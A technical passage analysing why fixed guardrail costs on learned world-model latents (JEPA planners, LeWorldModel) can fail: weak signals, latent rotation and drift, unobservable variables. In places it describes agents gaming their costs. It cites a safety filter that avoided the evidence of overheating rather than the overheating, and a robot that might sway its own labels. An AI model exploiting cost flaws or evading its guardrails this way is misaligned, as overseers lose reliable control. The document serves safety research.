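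Developers who train the encoder and the predictor together usually add some protection against total collapse. One option is a moving-average target network, a second copy of the encoder whose parameters slowly follow those of the first, for example by moving 1% of the way at each update. The predictor is trained to match latents from this slow copy, which receives no gradient. This makes collapse hard to reach but doesn't rule it out, because a constant encoder would still have zero error.

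VICReg (variance-invariance-covariance regularisation) adds penalties to the training objective. One grows when any of the latent's numbers varies too little across a batch of images. Another grows when two of the numbers rise and fall together, which would make one of them redundant.

LeWorldModel uses sketched isotropic Gaussian regularisation (SIGReg). At each training step, SIGReg draws random directions in the latent space, projects the batch of latents onto each one, and penalises the projected values for deviating from a standard normal distribution. With enough directions, this spreads the latents into a cloud with equal variance in every direction.

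Ivashkov and colleagues instead use inverse dynamics. They train the model so that the agent's action can be predicted from the latents before and after it, which is impossible if all latents are identical. DINO-WM's encoder is frozen, so it cannot collapse during training, but its features may not include the information a particular task requires.

VICReg and SIGReg control how the latents spread, but well-spread latents can still omit what a guardrail needs. An encoder could fill all 192 numbers with the lighting, the arm's pose and the tablecloth's pattern, and still satisfy SIGReg without encoding where the person's face is. *AVL-JEPA* (2026) points out that existing methods mostly protect global statistics such as variance and rank, while a model can selectively lose information about the effects of actions. *I Act Therefore I Am* (2026) makes a similar point about entropy, a measure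 of spread. An entropy term rules out the constant encoder, but a latent that thoroughly mixes the underlying variables can have exactly the same entropy as the true state.

An inverse dynamics objective requires more than spread-out latents, but the only information it requires them to keep is what reveals the robot's own actions. The latents can therefore omit a bystander who moves independently of the robot.

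### The tipped cup

A small example shows how a latent that has not collapsed can still mislead a planner. Suppose the latent has two numbers, the position of a cup along a table and a small signal for whether the cup has tipped over:

z = (position, 0.05 × tipped)

Here "tipped" is 1 for a tipped cup and 0 for an upright one. The goal image shows an upright cup at position 1.0, so its latent is (1.0, 0). The cost is the squared distance to that latent:

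upright cup at 0.8: (0.8 − 1.0)² + 0² = 0.04

tipped cup at 1.0: 0² + 0.05² = 0.0025

The planner chooses the tipped cup, whose cost is 16 times lower. It would choose a tipped cup at the goal over any upright cup more than 0.05 away from the goal. This can happen even if its predictions are perfect. Comparing predicted and true cost would not reveal the fault, because the same encoder produces the latents for both.

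A better cost function could still help in this case. A designer who knew about the second number could multiply it by 20 before computing the distance, and the tipped cup would then cost 1. But a prediction error of 0.05 in the second number would then look the same as a tipped cup. The weaker the signal, the larger the multiplier has to be, and the more it magnifies errors. If the signal is zero, the encoder has merged the two states and no multiplier can separate them.

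SIGReg would penalise this latent because its second number varies too little. The penalty goes away if the second number varies widely with something else, such as the brightness of the room, while tipping adds only 0.05. Multiplying by 20 then magnifies the effect of brightness as well.

Jiaming Hu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) analyse the same problem in general in *Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models*. They define the metric leverage of a direction in latent space as its expected contribution to the squared distance between two random latents, and show that along each principal axis of the latents it equals twice the variance. If the cup's position is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and half the cups are tipped, independently of position, then position has a leverage of about 0.167 and tipping 0.00125, so position contributes about 133 times as much to the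 expected squared distance. They also prove that the correlation between latent distance and true distance can be arbitrarily close to zero even when a linear readout recovers the state exactly.

Their measurements suggest that this happens in practice. For LeWorldModel, the rank correlation between latent distance and distance in the task's true state was 0.13 on Push-T and 0.00 on Cube, where a robot arm moves a block. Yet readouts recovered most of the state accurately. A low correlation therefore doesn't prove that the encoder has lost the information, and a cost that uses a readout might work where distance to a goal image fails.

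### When the cost trains the encoder

LeCun's design allows gradients of the cost to adjust the encoder, and this training can turn a good latent into the bad one above. Suppose the second number is k × tipped, with k = 1 at first, so that a tipped cup at the goal costs 1, and training adjusts k to lower the cost on images of such cups. The cost is k² and its gradient is 2k, so with a learning rate of 0.1 each step multiplies k by 0.8. After 13 steps k is about 0.055 and the cost has fallen to 0.003, although the cups are still tipped.

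Researchers in anomaly detection know this failure well. A method called Deep SVDD trains an encoder G with weights W to place normal examples xᵢ close to a fixed centre c, and afterwards treats anything far from the centre as suspicious. It minimises the average of

‖G(xᵢ; W) − c‖²

plus a penalty on large weights. This is a fixed cost on learned features, and training can lower it by changing the features. *Constrained Adaptive Projection with Pretrained Features for Anomaly Detection* (2021) explains the worst case. If all the weights are zero, the network gives the same output for every input, and if that output happens to be c, the loss is at its minimum. The distance is then constant and the detector fails, as *Interpretable Maximum Margin Deep Anomaly Detection* (2026) describes. The usual precautions, which *Simple and Effective Prevention of Mode Collapse in Deep One-Class Classification*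 (2020) lists, are to choose a centre that the all-zero network does not produce, to leave out bias terms, and to use only unbounded activation functions.

A planner's encoder is also trained on a prediction error and usually an anti-collapse term, which discourage a constant latent. But they don't protect any particular distinction between states, and the cost gradient pushes hardest to erase the distinctions that make the cost high. The simplest precaution is to use that gradient only to choose actions and stop it before it reaches the encoder.

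If the encoder trains on labels that mark which states are unsafe, and the loss penalises wrong scores instead of high ones, the encoder can lower the loss only by telling safe and unsafe states apart. Deep SAD, a version of Deep SVDD that uses some labelled anomalies, avoids the collapse if it has enough of them, according to *Deep Variational Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection* (2019).

### Irreversible events in the Sense experiments

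The most direct test of tipped cups comes from Haidong Hu (2026), in *The Sense Paradigm for World Models*. Hu built four small environments, each with one kind of event that the agent cannot undo:

- In Cup, a light push slides a cup a short way. A hard push slides it twice as far but tips it over with a probability of 80%.
- In Cliff, an agent on a 6-by-6 grid can walk off an edge.
- In Sokoban, an agent pushes a box that can get stuck against a wall or in a corner. Nothing in the image marks the box as stuck.
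- In Pendulum, a pole that leans too far falls and stays down.

Hu trained the same encoder and predictor in four ways: with a moving-average target, VICReg, LeWorldModel's method, and a new loss called Sense. Each version learned from 50,000 steps of random actions, shown as 32-by-32-pixel images.

The detection test measures whether distances in latent space reveal irreversible steps. For the three older methods, Hu scored each step by the distance between the latents before and after it. The result is an AUC, the probability that a random irreversible step scores higher than a random ordinary one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the planning test, the agent had to reach goals up to 40 steps away (15 in Pendulum) and failed if it ran out of time or caused an irreversible event.

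| Environment | AUC, moving average | AUC, VICReg | AUC, LeWorldModel | AUC, Sense | Failures at the farthest goals, older methods | Failures at the farthest goals, Sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 38–52% | 0% |
| Cliff | 0.92 | 0.63 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 41–76% | 1% |
| Sokoban | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 29–68% | 4% |
| Pendulum | 0.05 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.95 | 49–65% | 33% |

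LeWorldModel's distances were nearly useless for detecting danger, although its latents were far from collapse. Like VICReg's, they effectively used 25 to 32 of the 32 available dimensions. The moving-average method detected danger well in three environments but nearly collapsed in Pendulum, where its latents effectively used 1.6 dimensions.

The LeWorldModel planner succeeded in at least 96% of trials in every environment when goals were only three steps away. A developer who tested only nearby goals would have seen little wrong. All three older methods failed more often as the distance to the goal increased, and in Cup and Cliff most of the failures were irreversible events.

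Hu then tested whether bad predictions caused the failures by replacing the learned predictions with exact ones from the true physics. LeWorldModel and VICReg still failed in 42% and 41% of Cliff trials, and in 54% and 46% of Cup trials. This control makes the fourth of the five premises true, and the planner still tips cups, so the fault lies in the latents and the distance between them.

In a further test in Cliff, the agent looked only one step ahead, and the direct path to each goal crossed the edge. With LeWorldModel, it reached none of the goals and fell in 64% of runs. With Sense, it reached 87% of them and never fell.

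Sense replaces the usual distance with a directed one, which can differ between the way there and the way back:

d(x → y) = sum over i of max(yᵢ − xᵢ, 0)

Suppose an upright cup has the latent (0.4, 3) and a tipped cup has (0.5, 0), where the numbers are invented. The distance counts only increases, so it is 0.1 from upright to tipped and 3 from tipped to upright. In training, the encoder receives a state and a batch of candidates, and must place the candidate that came later in the same recording closer than the others. Tipped cups never become upright in the recordings, so the loss pushes up the distance from tipped to upright without anyone labelling tipping as bad. The loss also discourages collapse, because an encoder that gives every state the same latent can do no better than a uniform guess among the candidates.

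The planner minimises the round trip, d(x → y) + d(y → x), which is the same in both directions. Hu therefore trained another version of the encoder with a symmetric distance and kept everything else the same. With that version, 33% of Cup trials and 7% of Cliff trials ended in an irreversible event, compared with none for Sense in either task. In Pendulum, using a directed distance made no real difference to planning, and about a fifth of trials ended in a fall with either version.

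These results are strong evidence that preventing collapse does not make latent distance safe to plan with. They are weaker evidence that the encoder loses information, because the detection test uses distances and does not fit a readout for "tipped". The experiments are also small, as Hu acknowledges, with toy images, 32-dimensional latents and three random seeds per result. On a larger navigation benchmark without irreversible events, Sense reached the goal in every episode and LeWorldModel in 91% of them.

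A return distance would not replace a guardrail in the kitchen. Swinging a knife past somebody's face is dangerous but easy to reverse, so its return distance would be short. The encoder also needs recordings of cups tipping over to learn that tipping is permanent, and nobody wants to collect similar recordings of people getting hurt.

### Supervising the encoder with physical measurements

Standard robot benchmarks show the same problem. *PhyLatent* (Zeng, Ren and colleagues, 2026) replays a failed attempt by LeWorldModel to move a cube to a target. The chosen plan left the cube 10.00 cm from the goal, while another plan that CEM had considered would have left it 1.49 cm away. When *PhyLatent* runs both plans in the simulator and encodes the real outcomes, the worse outcome has a cost of 207 and the better one 345. The predictor played no part in that ranking, so this is gaming in the sense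 of a low true cost with a bad result.

They picked this case as an illustration, but also measured how common such errors are. They compared each of many images with one physically similar image and one very different image, and counted how often the different image was at least as close in latent space as the similar one. LeWorldModel failed in 45.5% of comparisons on the cube task and in 38% to 48% across four tasks, while guessing would fail about half the time.

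Zhu, Penachio and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models*, call an encoder "lazy" if it avoids collapse but keeps only what it needs for a low prediction error. In their example, a white ball bounces around by itself and the agent controls a red ball. LeWorldModel's latent distances correlated at 0.40 with the white ball's position and at −0.0008 with the red ball's, and planning succeeded about 1% of the time. Zhu and colleagues conclude that avoiding collapse is "necessary, but not sufficient".

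Both papers address this with physical supervision. During training, a small extra network predicts measured quantities, such as object positions, from the latent, and its errors train the encoder to keep that information. Developers can remove the extra network afterwards. Physical supervision raised success on the one-white-ball task from 1.1% to 92.4% for four-step plans and from zero to 62.1% for eight-step plans. Zeng and colleagues combined it with several other training terms and raised success on the cube task from 69.7% to 81.7%.

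Other groups report similar gains. *Is Forward Prediction Enough?* (Yan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that readouts could barely recover the rotation of a robot's gripper from LeWorldModel's latents, with a correlation of at most 0.11. Supervising the encoder with the robot's own joint and gripper measurements raised the correlation to 0.98. On a real two-armed robot, policies built on the supervised encoder succeeded in 79.3% of trials, against 60.0% without the supervision. *Toward Physically Grounded JEPA World Models for Goal-Conditioned Robotic Planning* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) added measured states to a model trained with inverse dynamics. Success rose on all four tasks, with the largest gain on Reacher, from 63% to 85%.

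The gains are uneven, however. When Zeng and colleagues added only state prediction, success rose on two tasks but fell from 82% to 67% on Reacher. Jiaming Hu and colleagues compared state prediction with a term that makes latent distances correlate with true distances. They tested both on five tasks with two search methods. The distance term improved average success in all ten combinations of task and search method, while state prediction helped in seven.

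A planner that minimises distance to a goal image therefore needs more than a latent that contains the state. An intrinsic cost could use a readout instead. Zhu and colleagues suggest keeping the extra network after training for this purpose, to penalise predicted collisions or other violations of explicit rules.

Physical supervision also requires someone to decide in advance which quantities matter. An encoder trained to report the cube and the gripper may not represent a face, so a guardrail written after training may need a variable that nobody supervised. In a navigation task where Zeng and colleagues supervised only the agent's position, planning still degraded sharply when they changed the background or textures.

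### Variables the camera cannot see

Supervision cannot put a quantity into the latent if the sensor data contain no information about it. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) tests this with latent safety filters. Such a filter uses a world model and a classifier that scores latents as safe or unsafe. It monitors another controller's proposed actions and takes over if they would lead to an unsafe state. The classifier resembles a guardrail in LeCun's design because it scores predicted latents and stays fixed while the robot operates.

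In the first experiment, a robot arm held a pan of wax on a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax exceeded 72°C. A filter with both an ordinary camera and an infrared camera lifted the pan in all 20 trials, while one with only the ordinary camera failed to lift it in 17 of 20. The world model learned by reconstructing images, so the problem is not limited to JEPAs.

In a simulated version, such a filter avoided the evidence of a failure instead of the failure itself. A vehicle starts in a hot region and must leave before it overheats, but the ordinary camera shows burn damage only after the vehicle has left. The filter trained on those images learned to stop the vehicle inside the hot region, where it overheated without the images ever showing damage. The normal camera view already hid the failure, so no tampering was needed.

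Kim and colleagues propose that developers estimate, before deployment, how much the encoded images reduce uncertainty about safety. For the wax, images from the ordinary camera removed 22% of that uncertainty, and images from the infrared camera removed 80%. Accuracy alone would have hidden much of this difference, because a classifier using the ordinary images was still right 87% of the time.

They also trained the world model to reconstruct infrared images from ordinary ones, so that the deployed robot would need no infrared camera. The resulting filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials. But its latents contained no more information about the current danger than before, and it intervened earlier and at more variable temperatures than the filter with the infrared camera. It had apparently learned that lifting the pan helps, but not how to detect when the wax is about to overheat.

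In a second experiment, the robot tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice, and was not supposed to spill any. The camera could show a spill but not whether the bottle was full. With only the camera, the model predicted a spill probability below 20% for more than half of the movements that caused a spill. Adding a touch sensor reduced this to once in 50 trials.

Kim and colleagues then used 50 recorded spills to set a threshold for each model, so that the filter would let through about 12% of the movements that cause spills. The threshold was a predicted probability of 2% for the camera alone and 24% with touch. With full bottles, both versions spilled in 14% of trials. With empty bottles, where pouring was harmless, the version with touch allowed pouring in 60% of trials and the camera-only version in 18%. The stricter threshold made the camera-only filter about as safe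 as the one with touch, but it also blocked most harmless movements.

That safety level also depends on new trials resembling the recorded ones. Here a separate policy proposed the movements without using the filter. A planner that searched for movements with low predicted risk would favour those whose risk the model underestimates, so the 12% target would no longer apply.

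## A fixed cost on features that rotate or change with training

Even when an encoder keeps everything a guardrail needs, the guardrail can be hard to specify in advance, because a cost function has to use particular numbers in the latent and those numbers have no meaning before training. An engineer who requires the first number to stay above −1 cannot know whether it will represent the distance to a person, the speed of the arm or a blend of the two. Training at least partly determines what each number represents, but further training may change it.

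### What training pins down

In *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026) prove how far the LeJEPA training method determines the learned latents under ideal conditions. LeJEPA pulls the latents of related images, such as two nearby frames of a video, towards each other. It uses SIGReg to keep the overall distribution of latents close to a standard normal.

The proof describes the world by N hidden variables, w, such as positions and speeds. They are independent of each other and normally distributed, with mean 0 and variance 1. All of them change from one frame to the next by the same rule:

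w′ = ρw + √(1 − ρ²) η

Here ρ, a number between 0 and 1, is the correlation between a variable's present and next value, and η is fresh random noise. An unknown process, which may distort the variables heavily, turns w into an image, and the encoder turns the image into a latent z of N numbers. Suppose the latents have exactly a standard normal distribution, and related latents lie as close together on average as they can. Then

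z = Qw

where Q is a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection. Klindt and colleagues call this Theorem 1, and they checked the proof by computer.

The result depends on how well each number in the latent predicts its own next value. Since SIGReg fixes the spread of the latents, training can bring related latents closer only by raising that correlation. Any number in the latent can be split into a linear function of w, a quadratic part, a cubic part and so on. If these make up shares p₁, p₂, p₃, … of its variance, the correlation is

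p₁ρ + p₂ρ² + p₃ρ³ + …

With ρ = 0.9, a purely linear number has a correlation of 0.9. If a fifth of its variance is quadratic, the correlation drops to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.81 = 0.882, so training removes the quadratic distortion. But w₁ and the mixture (w₁ + w₂)/√2 both have a correlation of exactly 0.9, so training does not determine the rotation.

In simulations that met the assumptions, linear readouts recovered more than 99.9% of the variance for up to 4,096 variables, provided training batches were large enough. LeJEPA has no predictor, unlike the planners in earlier sections, but adding one hardly changed recovery in a test with eight variables.

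Real training only comes close to the ideal conditions. For that case, Klindt and colleagues bound the mean squared distance between z and Qw by

D + (ε + D)²

where ε measures how far the spread of the latents is from the target, and D grows with the remaining gap between related latents. If both are 0.05, the bound is 0.06. That sounds harmless, but it is an average over all states. If the whole error fell on the rarest 1% of states, their latents could be off by about 2.4 standard deviations, and a guardrail is mostly about rare states.

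### Which costs survive a rotation

Klindt and colleagues also prove that an unknown rotation does no harm to planning if the cost ignores rotations (Theorem 4). The condition is

C(Rz) = C(z) for every rotation or reflection R

A planner that minimises such a cost in the learned latents chooses the same actions, at the same total cost, as one that works with the true variables.

Taken literally, the condition means the cost can depend only on the latent's length, because any two latents of the same length are a rotation apart. Suppose d is the distance between the arm and the nearest person, rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1, and everything else is at its average. An arm unusually close to the person, at d = −1.5, then has a latent of the same length as an arm unusually far away, at d = 1.5. The cost can penalise both states for being unusual, but it can't penalise the close one more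 than the far one.

Distance to a goal passes in a looser sense. If the state and the goal rotate together, the distance between them does not change:

‖Qw − Qw\*‖² = ‖w − w\*‖²

Planners such as LeWorldModel use the same encoder for the goal image and the current image, so they meet this condition without anyone having to know Q. A cost that depends on one specific coordinate of the latent does not meet it.

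Suppose the world has just two variables, the distance d and the speed v of the arm, both rescaled in the same way. Before training, an engineer writes a guardrail that fires when the first number in the latent is below −1. If training happens to produce the latent (d, v), the guardrail works as planned. With the arm close to the person and at average speed, d = −1.5 and v = 0:

latent = (d, v) = (−1.5, 0), and the guardrail fires

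Another training run could produce the same latents turned by 90 degrees. The first number is now −v:

latent = (−v, d) = (0, −1.5), and the guardrail stays silent

The second number still contains all the information about distance, but the guardrail now fires whenever the speed v exceeds 1, however far away the person is. Monitoring how often it fires would not reveal the change, because d falls below −1 and v rises above 1 equally often, in about 16% of states. Since distance and speed are independent, however, the guardrail fires in only about 16% of the states it was meant to catch.

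In this example, a rotation of more than about 48 degrees, well short of 90, is enough to keep the guardrail from triggering at d = −1.5. A random rotation of a 192-number latent would leave very little of d in any one number, so the first number would typically move by only about 0.1 when d goes from 0 to −1.5.

The same rotation does not change the distance between a state and a goal if both are encoded after it. If the goal is d = 0.5 and v = 0, its squared distance from the state above is 4 before and after the rotation. Comparing the state's new latent with a goal latent saved before the rotation would instead give 2.5. *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* (Wang, 2026) also relies on rotation preserving distances. Experiments with planners that re-encode their goal can therefore succeed without testing this weakness of named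 coordinates.

### Writing the cost after training

In an appendix, Klindt and colleagues list more costs that a rotation leaves intact, including weighted sums of the latent's numbers, provided someone specifies the weights in the learned coordinates. The encoder, the model of the dynamics and the cost have to be "mutually consistent in the learned coordinates", which is possible only if the encoder comes first.

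Under the conditions of Theorem 1, every true variable is a weighted sum of the latent's numbers, so an engineer can correct for the rotation by finding the weights from labelled examples. In the two-variable world, two examples are enough. An image with d = 1 and v = 0 has the rotated latent (0, 1), and an image with d = 0 and v = 1 has the latent (−1, 0). The only weighted sum that gives the correct distances, 1 and 0, is the second number alone. A guardrail on that sum fires at d = −1.5, as intended. For a latent with 192 numbers, the engineer needs at least 192 labelled images, and more if the labels contain errors.

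Some training methods leave the engineer less to find out. *I Act Therefore I Am* proves that a JEPA can recover each variable separately if the agent's actions affect the variables in sufficiently different ways. The theorem requires at least 2N + 1 such actions for N variables, or five for the arm's distance and speed. It rules out blends of the two, but they may appear in either order, and each may be stretched or reversed. A rule that the first number must stay above −1 could therefore still refer to the wrong variable. It might also never be triggered, since the theorem concerns encoders whose outputs lie between 0 and 1. The engineer still has to find out which number carries the distance, in which direction it runs and where the danger begins. But the rule needs only one cut-off on one number, which a few labelled examples should reveal.

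Wang instead builds part of the meaning into the encoder. When the whole scene turns by some angle, the latent must turn in a prescribed way, whatever the values of the trainable weights. After training, this relation still held to about one part in a million. On Push-T, planning errors were the same for orientations included in training and those left out, though Wang stresses that equal errors can still be large. An engineer could rely on the prescribed rotation before training starts, but would still not know which part of the latent represents the cup and which represents the person.

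All this assumes that labels are available, and Byrnes doubts that they would be for the drives that matter most. He wrote in the discussion under his post that labelling could become much harder if the cost is computed from latents instead of video, because a latent also reflects how the AI conceives of what it sees. If someone in the room feels physically well but is in distress, Byrnes would want a low cost when the latent represents the physical wellbeing and a high cost when it represents the distress. A person who sees only the video cannot tell which of the two the latent represents. This is a real difficulty for empathy but a much smaller one for distance, which people can measure with a tape measure.

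### An arm that learns from its own movements

Klindt and colleagues tested the theory on Reacher, a simulated arm whose pose is fully described by two joint angles, one at the shoulder and one at the wrist. They trained encoders on pairs of 64-by-64-pixel images of the arm, always with the same target in view, and varied only the source of the poses.

Some encoders learned from random poses drawn to fit the theory, with normally distributed angles that changed by the rule above. For correlations of 0.9 and higher, a linear fit between angles and latents reached an R² of 0.95, which means that it explained 95% of the variance. Other encoders learned from 10,000 recordings of an arm that was reaching for targets under the control of a trained policy. These results depended on how many frames lay between the two images of a pair:

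| Frames between the images | Latent explained by the angles (R²) | Shoulder read from the latent (R²) | Wrist read from the latent (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.39 | 0.71 | −0.03 |
| 4 | −0.05 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| 16 | 0.44 | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| 64 | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.77 |

A negative value means the fit did worse than always guessing the average. The angles never explained more than half the variance in the latents, so the latents were far from a rotation of the true variables. A cost that uses a readout depends on the last two columns, which look better. With eight frames between images, linear readouts recovered about 80% of the variance in both joints.

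A guardrail can miss many more harmful states when its linear readout explains 80% of the variance rather than 95%. If the variables are normally distributed, a readout with an R² of 0.8 gives an average reading of −1.2 when the true value is −1.5, with a standard deviation of 0.4. A guardrail set at −1 would miss such a state about 31% of the time, compared with about 3% for an R² of 0.95. Moving the threshold to −0.8 would catch more of these states but also block more harmless ones.

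The recordings broke several assumptions. The policy favoured two wrist positions, so the wrist angle was far from normally distributed, and the two joints changed at different speeds. The shoulder could also turn past a full half-circle, where very different angles give the same picture. The experiment does not separate these possible causes of the drop. It also scored every readout on random poses, even for encoders trained on recordings, so part of the drop may reflect poses that the policy rarely visited.

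That is little reassurance for LeCun's agent, which is supposed to learn from its own experience while its planner steers it towards states with a low cost. If the guardrail works, the robot seldom comes close to a face, so the encoder gets few images from which to learn what "close to a face" looks like. Klindt and colleagues recommend exploration that resembles a random walk, in which the agent moves equally in all directions. That is reasonable for a simulated arm but would be dangerous for a kitchen robot holding a knife.

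Differences in speed can also cause a latent to leave out a variable. Suppose the position of the arm has a correlation of 0.99 from one frame to the next, and the position of a person's face, which moves faster, has a correlation of 0.95. A quadratic function of the arm's position has a correlation of 0.99² ≈ 0.98, which is still higher than the face's. A latent with room for two numbers therefore scores best if it stores the arm's position twice, once directly and once in this quadratic form, and leaves out the face. Klindt and colleagues observed this kind of substitution in their experiments. According to their analysis, LeJEPA avoids it only if the fastest variable changes less than twice as fast as the slowest.

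### When training continues

An engineer who writes the intrinsic cost after training can get its meaning right initially, but LeCun's world model keeps learning while the cost stays the same. In the same discussion, Byrnes asked how an immutable cost is supposed to work with latents that change through learning, and admitted to being confused about it. This question is separate from the post's main argument, which is about whether anyone knows what the cost should contain.

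Theorem 1 shows why such drift could go unnoticed. Every rotation of the ideal latents has exactly the same training loss, so the objective does not return them to the orientation they had when the cost was written. If each night's training turns the two-number latent by 5 degrees, clockwise or anticlockwise at random, the typical turn after 100 nights is about 50 degrees, which is enough to disable the guardrail at d = −1.5. The predictor has learned along with the encoder, so its errors are no larger than before. The latents still have a standard normal distribution, and the cost function is unchanged.

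The size of the nightly turn is invented, and real encoders may drift more slowly or in other ways. But latents can change quickly at some stages of training. In simulations by Klindt and colleagues, the share of variance that a linear readout could recover rose slowly at first, then jumped to its final value within a few hundred training steps. A readout fitted before the jump would almost certainly need replacing after it. The training curves do not show how long a readout fitted later would have lasted if training had continued, because recovery can stay high while the latents rotate.

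Developers can check for this with a fixed set of test images whose correct readings they know. After each round of training, they encode the images again and compute the cost. In the rotation example, an image with d = −1.5 would give a reading of 0, making the fault obvious. The check covers only situations that the developers thought to include in the test set.

Drift also affects the critic, even though the critic is trainable. If its memory stores past states as latents, an old entry may now represent a different situation, and the critic learns to associate the old cost with that situation. Storing the original images and re-encoding them would fix the outdated latents, but the recorded costs would also need to be recomputed with an intrinsic cost that still scores the new latents correctly.

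Roman Leventov offered an answer to Byrnes's question in replies about making LeCun's design safer, which grew into the post *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* (2023). He treats immutability as a matter of degree. Engineers will revise even the "immutable" cost between versions of the system, so it is a part that learns very slowly. They can slow the world model's learning in the same way, giving the critic, any tools that interpret the latents and people's own understanding of the system time to keep up. Leventov thought that the most abstract levels of the world model might have to stay nearly the same for five years at a time so that society could adjust to them.

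The proposal is sensible, but slowing the drift delays the guardrail's failure without preventing it. If the features rotated 2.5 degrees a night instead of 5, the guardrail would last about 400 nights instead of 100. The extra time helps only if somebody uses it to check the cost and correct it. In practice, Leventov's answer probably means keeping the world model fixed within each version and carefully reviewing the cost before the next one.

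### Ontological crises

The problem is older than JEPAs and does not depend on neural networks. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) describes an agent whose goal refers to states in its model of the world, or ontology. If the agent replaces that model with a better one, the goal may no longer be defined. For example, an agent whose model uses classical physics might aim to keep a room at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. A quantum model may not contain atoms as clearly defined objects, so the agent would have nothing to apply its goal to.

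De Blanc's solution is to translate new states back into old ones. If U assigns a utility to every state of the old model, and φ maps each state of the new model to the old model, then the agent can use

U(φ(new state))

If the map is uncertain, it assigns each new state a probability distribution over old states, and the agent uses the expected utility under that distribution.

To find φ, de Blanc also introduces a map in the opposite direction and adjusts both maps until each model can be used in place of the other. Translating a new state into the old model, predicting the effect of an action there and translating the result back should give the same prediction as the new model. The two models should also predict the same readings from the agent's sensors. De Blanc adds up the mismatches and lowers the total by hill climbing, which makes small changes to the maps and keeps those that reduce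 it.

The test case is an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares and whose goal is to stand at the right end. It can move left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between. Then it discovers that the corridor has five squares. In the best of ten runs, the map matched the two ends with the old ends, and the second and fourth squares with the two old inner squares. It split the new middle square almost evenly between those two inner squares. The agent's goal carried over as one would hope, with a utility of 1 for the right end and 0 everywhere else.

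The result is less neat if the goal concerns the inside of the corridor. Suppose the second square from the left had been dangerous, with a cost of 1. Under the same map, the costs of the five new squares are

0, 1, 0.503, 0, 0

The middle square now counts as half dangerous. It may be safe or just as dangerous as its neighbour, but the old goal doesn't cover a square that did not exist in the old model. A guardrail that blocks everything above 0.6 would let the agent in, while one with a threshold of 0.4 would keep it out.

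De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and admits that it becomes too slow for large models. It also needs models with a finite number of states and the same sensors and actions. Designers could instead define the goal on the agent's sensor readings, which keep their form when the model changes. De Blanc rejects this option because designers care about the world, and a sensor reading is a stand-in that the agent may learn to manipulate.

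Sensor readings are quite useful for some of LeCun's drives, although no such sensor exists for human distress. A battery gauge or a force gauge does not drift when the encoder changes. The planner still needs a readout to estimate future readings from predicted latents, but the gauge supplies the correct value a moment later, so the robot can detect and repair a stale readout without human help.

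### Freezing, refitting and aligning

The simplest way to preserve the meaning of the latents is to stop training the encoder. The same image then always gives the same latent, so a cost that was right for that image stays right. The predictor can keep learning, so the robot can still get better at predicting the effects of its actions. DINO-WM already works with a frozen encoder, but freezing the encoder does not protect a planner from prediction errors.

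With a frozen encoder, the robot cannot learn to see anything new. If its owner buys an electric knife and the encoder represents it as a whisk, the guardrail for knives will treat it as a whisk until the next version of the encoder arrives, however much experience the robot gets in the kitchen. This conflicts with LeCun's design, which is meant to keep learning about the world.

Developers could keep a frozen encoder for the guardrail and let a second one learn for everything else. However, the guardrail has to score imagined futures, which have no camera images for the frozen encoder to process. The guardrail would therefore need its own predictor, trained on the frozen encoder's latents. The robot would then run two world models for every plan, and the guardrail's model would represent new situations less well.

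Refitting lets the encoder learn, then updates the readout after every round of training. The rule, such as "distance below −1 is dangerous", stays fixed, and only the function that finds the distance in the latent changes. This seems to be the best option for quantities an instrument can measure, since fresh labels take almost no effort to collect.

For other quantities, refitting the readout gives up part of what immutability was supposed to secure. Counting the readout as part of the perception system would technically satisfy LeCun's rule of immutability, but the agent's behaviour would still depend on a learned function that changes every night. If the labels come from people, the robot may be able to influence them, as the robot that polished only the hallway did. If the images come from the robot's recent experience, they will contain few dangerous situations, so the refitted readout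 will be least reliable in those situations.

Aligning applies de Blanc's idea to encoders. Developers keep the old cost and fit a map A that turns new latents into old ones. This is easier than in the corridor, because they can run the same stored images o₁, o₂, … through both encoders and choose A to minimise the sum of

‖A f_new(oᵢ) − f_old(oᵢ)‖²

The cost of a new latent z is then C(Az). If both encoders meet the conditions of Theorem 1, their latents differ only by a rotation, which A can undo exactly. In the two-variable example, A turns (0, −1.5) back into (−1.5, 0), and the guardrail triggers again. Fitting A requires no labelling and no human judgement that the robot could influence. But the fit needs a wide range of images, because a map that works for ordinary evenings may be wrong for an accident.

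The Reacher results suggest that encoders trained on goal-directed recordings may differ by more than a rotation. A more flexible map could still relate them, but fitting it would take more images and leave more room for errors that a planner could exploit. If developers align each version with the one before it, the errors of all the maps add up over the years. Aligning every version directly with the first avoids this, but relies on an encoder whose training data lacks later additions such as electric knives.

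Even a perfect map from the new latent to the old one cannot restore information that the new encoder has dropped. In an experiment with eight hidden variables and a smaller latent, Klindt and colleagues found that the encoder kept as many dimensions of the world as it had room for and lost the rest. Which ones it keeps is an open question. A kitchen has more than 192 variables, so a later round of training could drop the distance to a face to make room for something useful. The new encoder may also learn to distinguish two states that the old one merged, such as those involving the electric knife and the whisk. The map sends both states to the same old latent, so the guardrail still assigns them the same cost.

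## Latent distance as a cost: when closer does not mean better

Squared distance to a freshly encoded goal image avoids most of the problems caused by drifting features. But training still determines which states are near each other in latent space, and therefore what the fixed formula rewards. For such a cost to guide a planner, states closer to the goal in the world must also be closer to it in latent space, at least roughly, across all the states the planner may compare.

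### Moving away from the goal in TwoRoom

Singh (2026), in *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, tested this in TwoRoom, a simulated floor plan in which a dot moves between two rooms through a door. Singh used an independent reproduction of LeWorldModel, whose planner predicts 25 steps at a time. The model reached 94% of goals 25 steps away but only 26% of goals 100 steps away.

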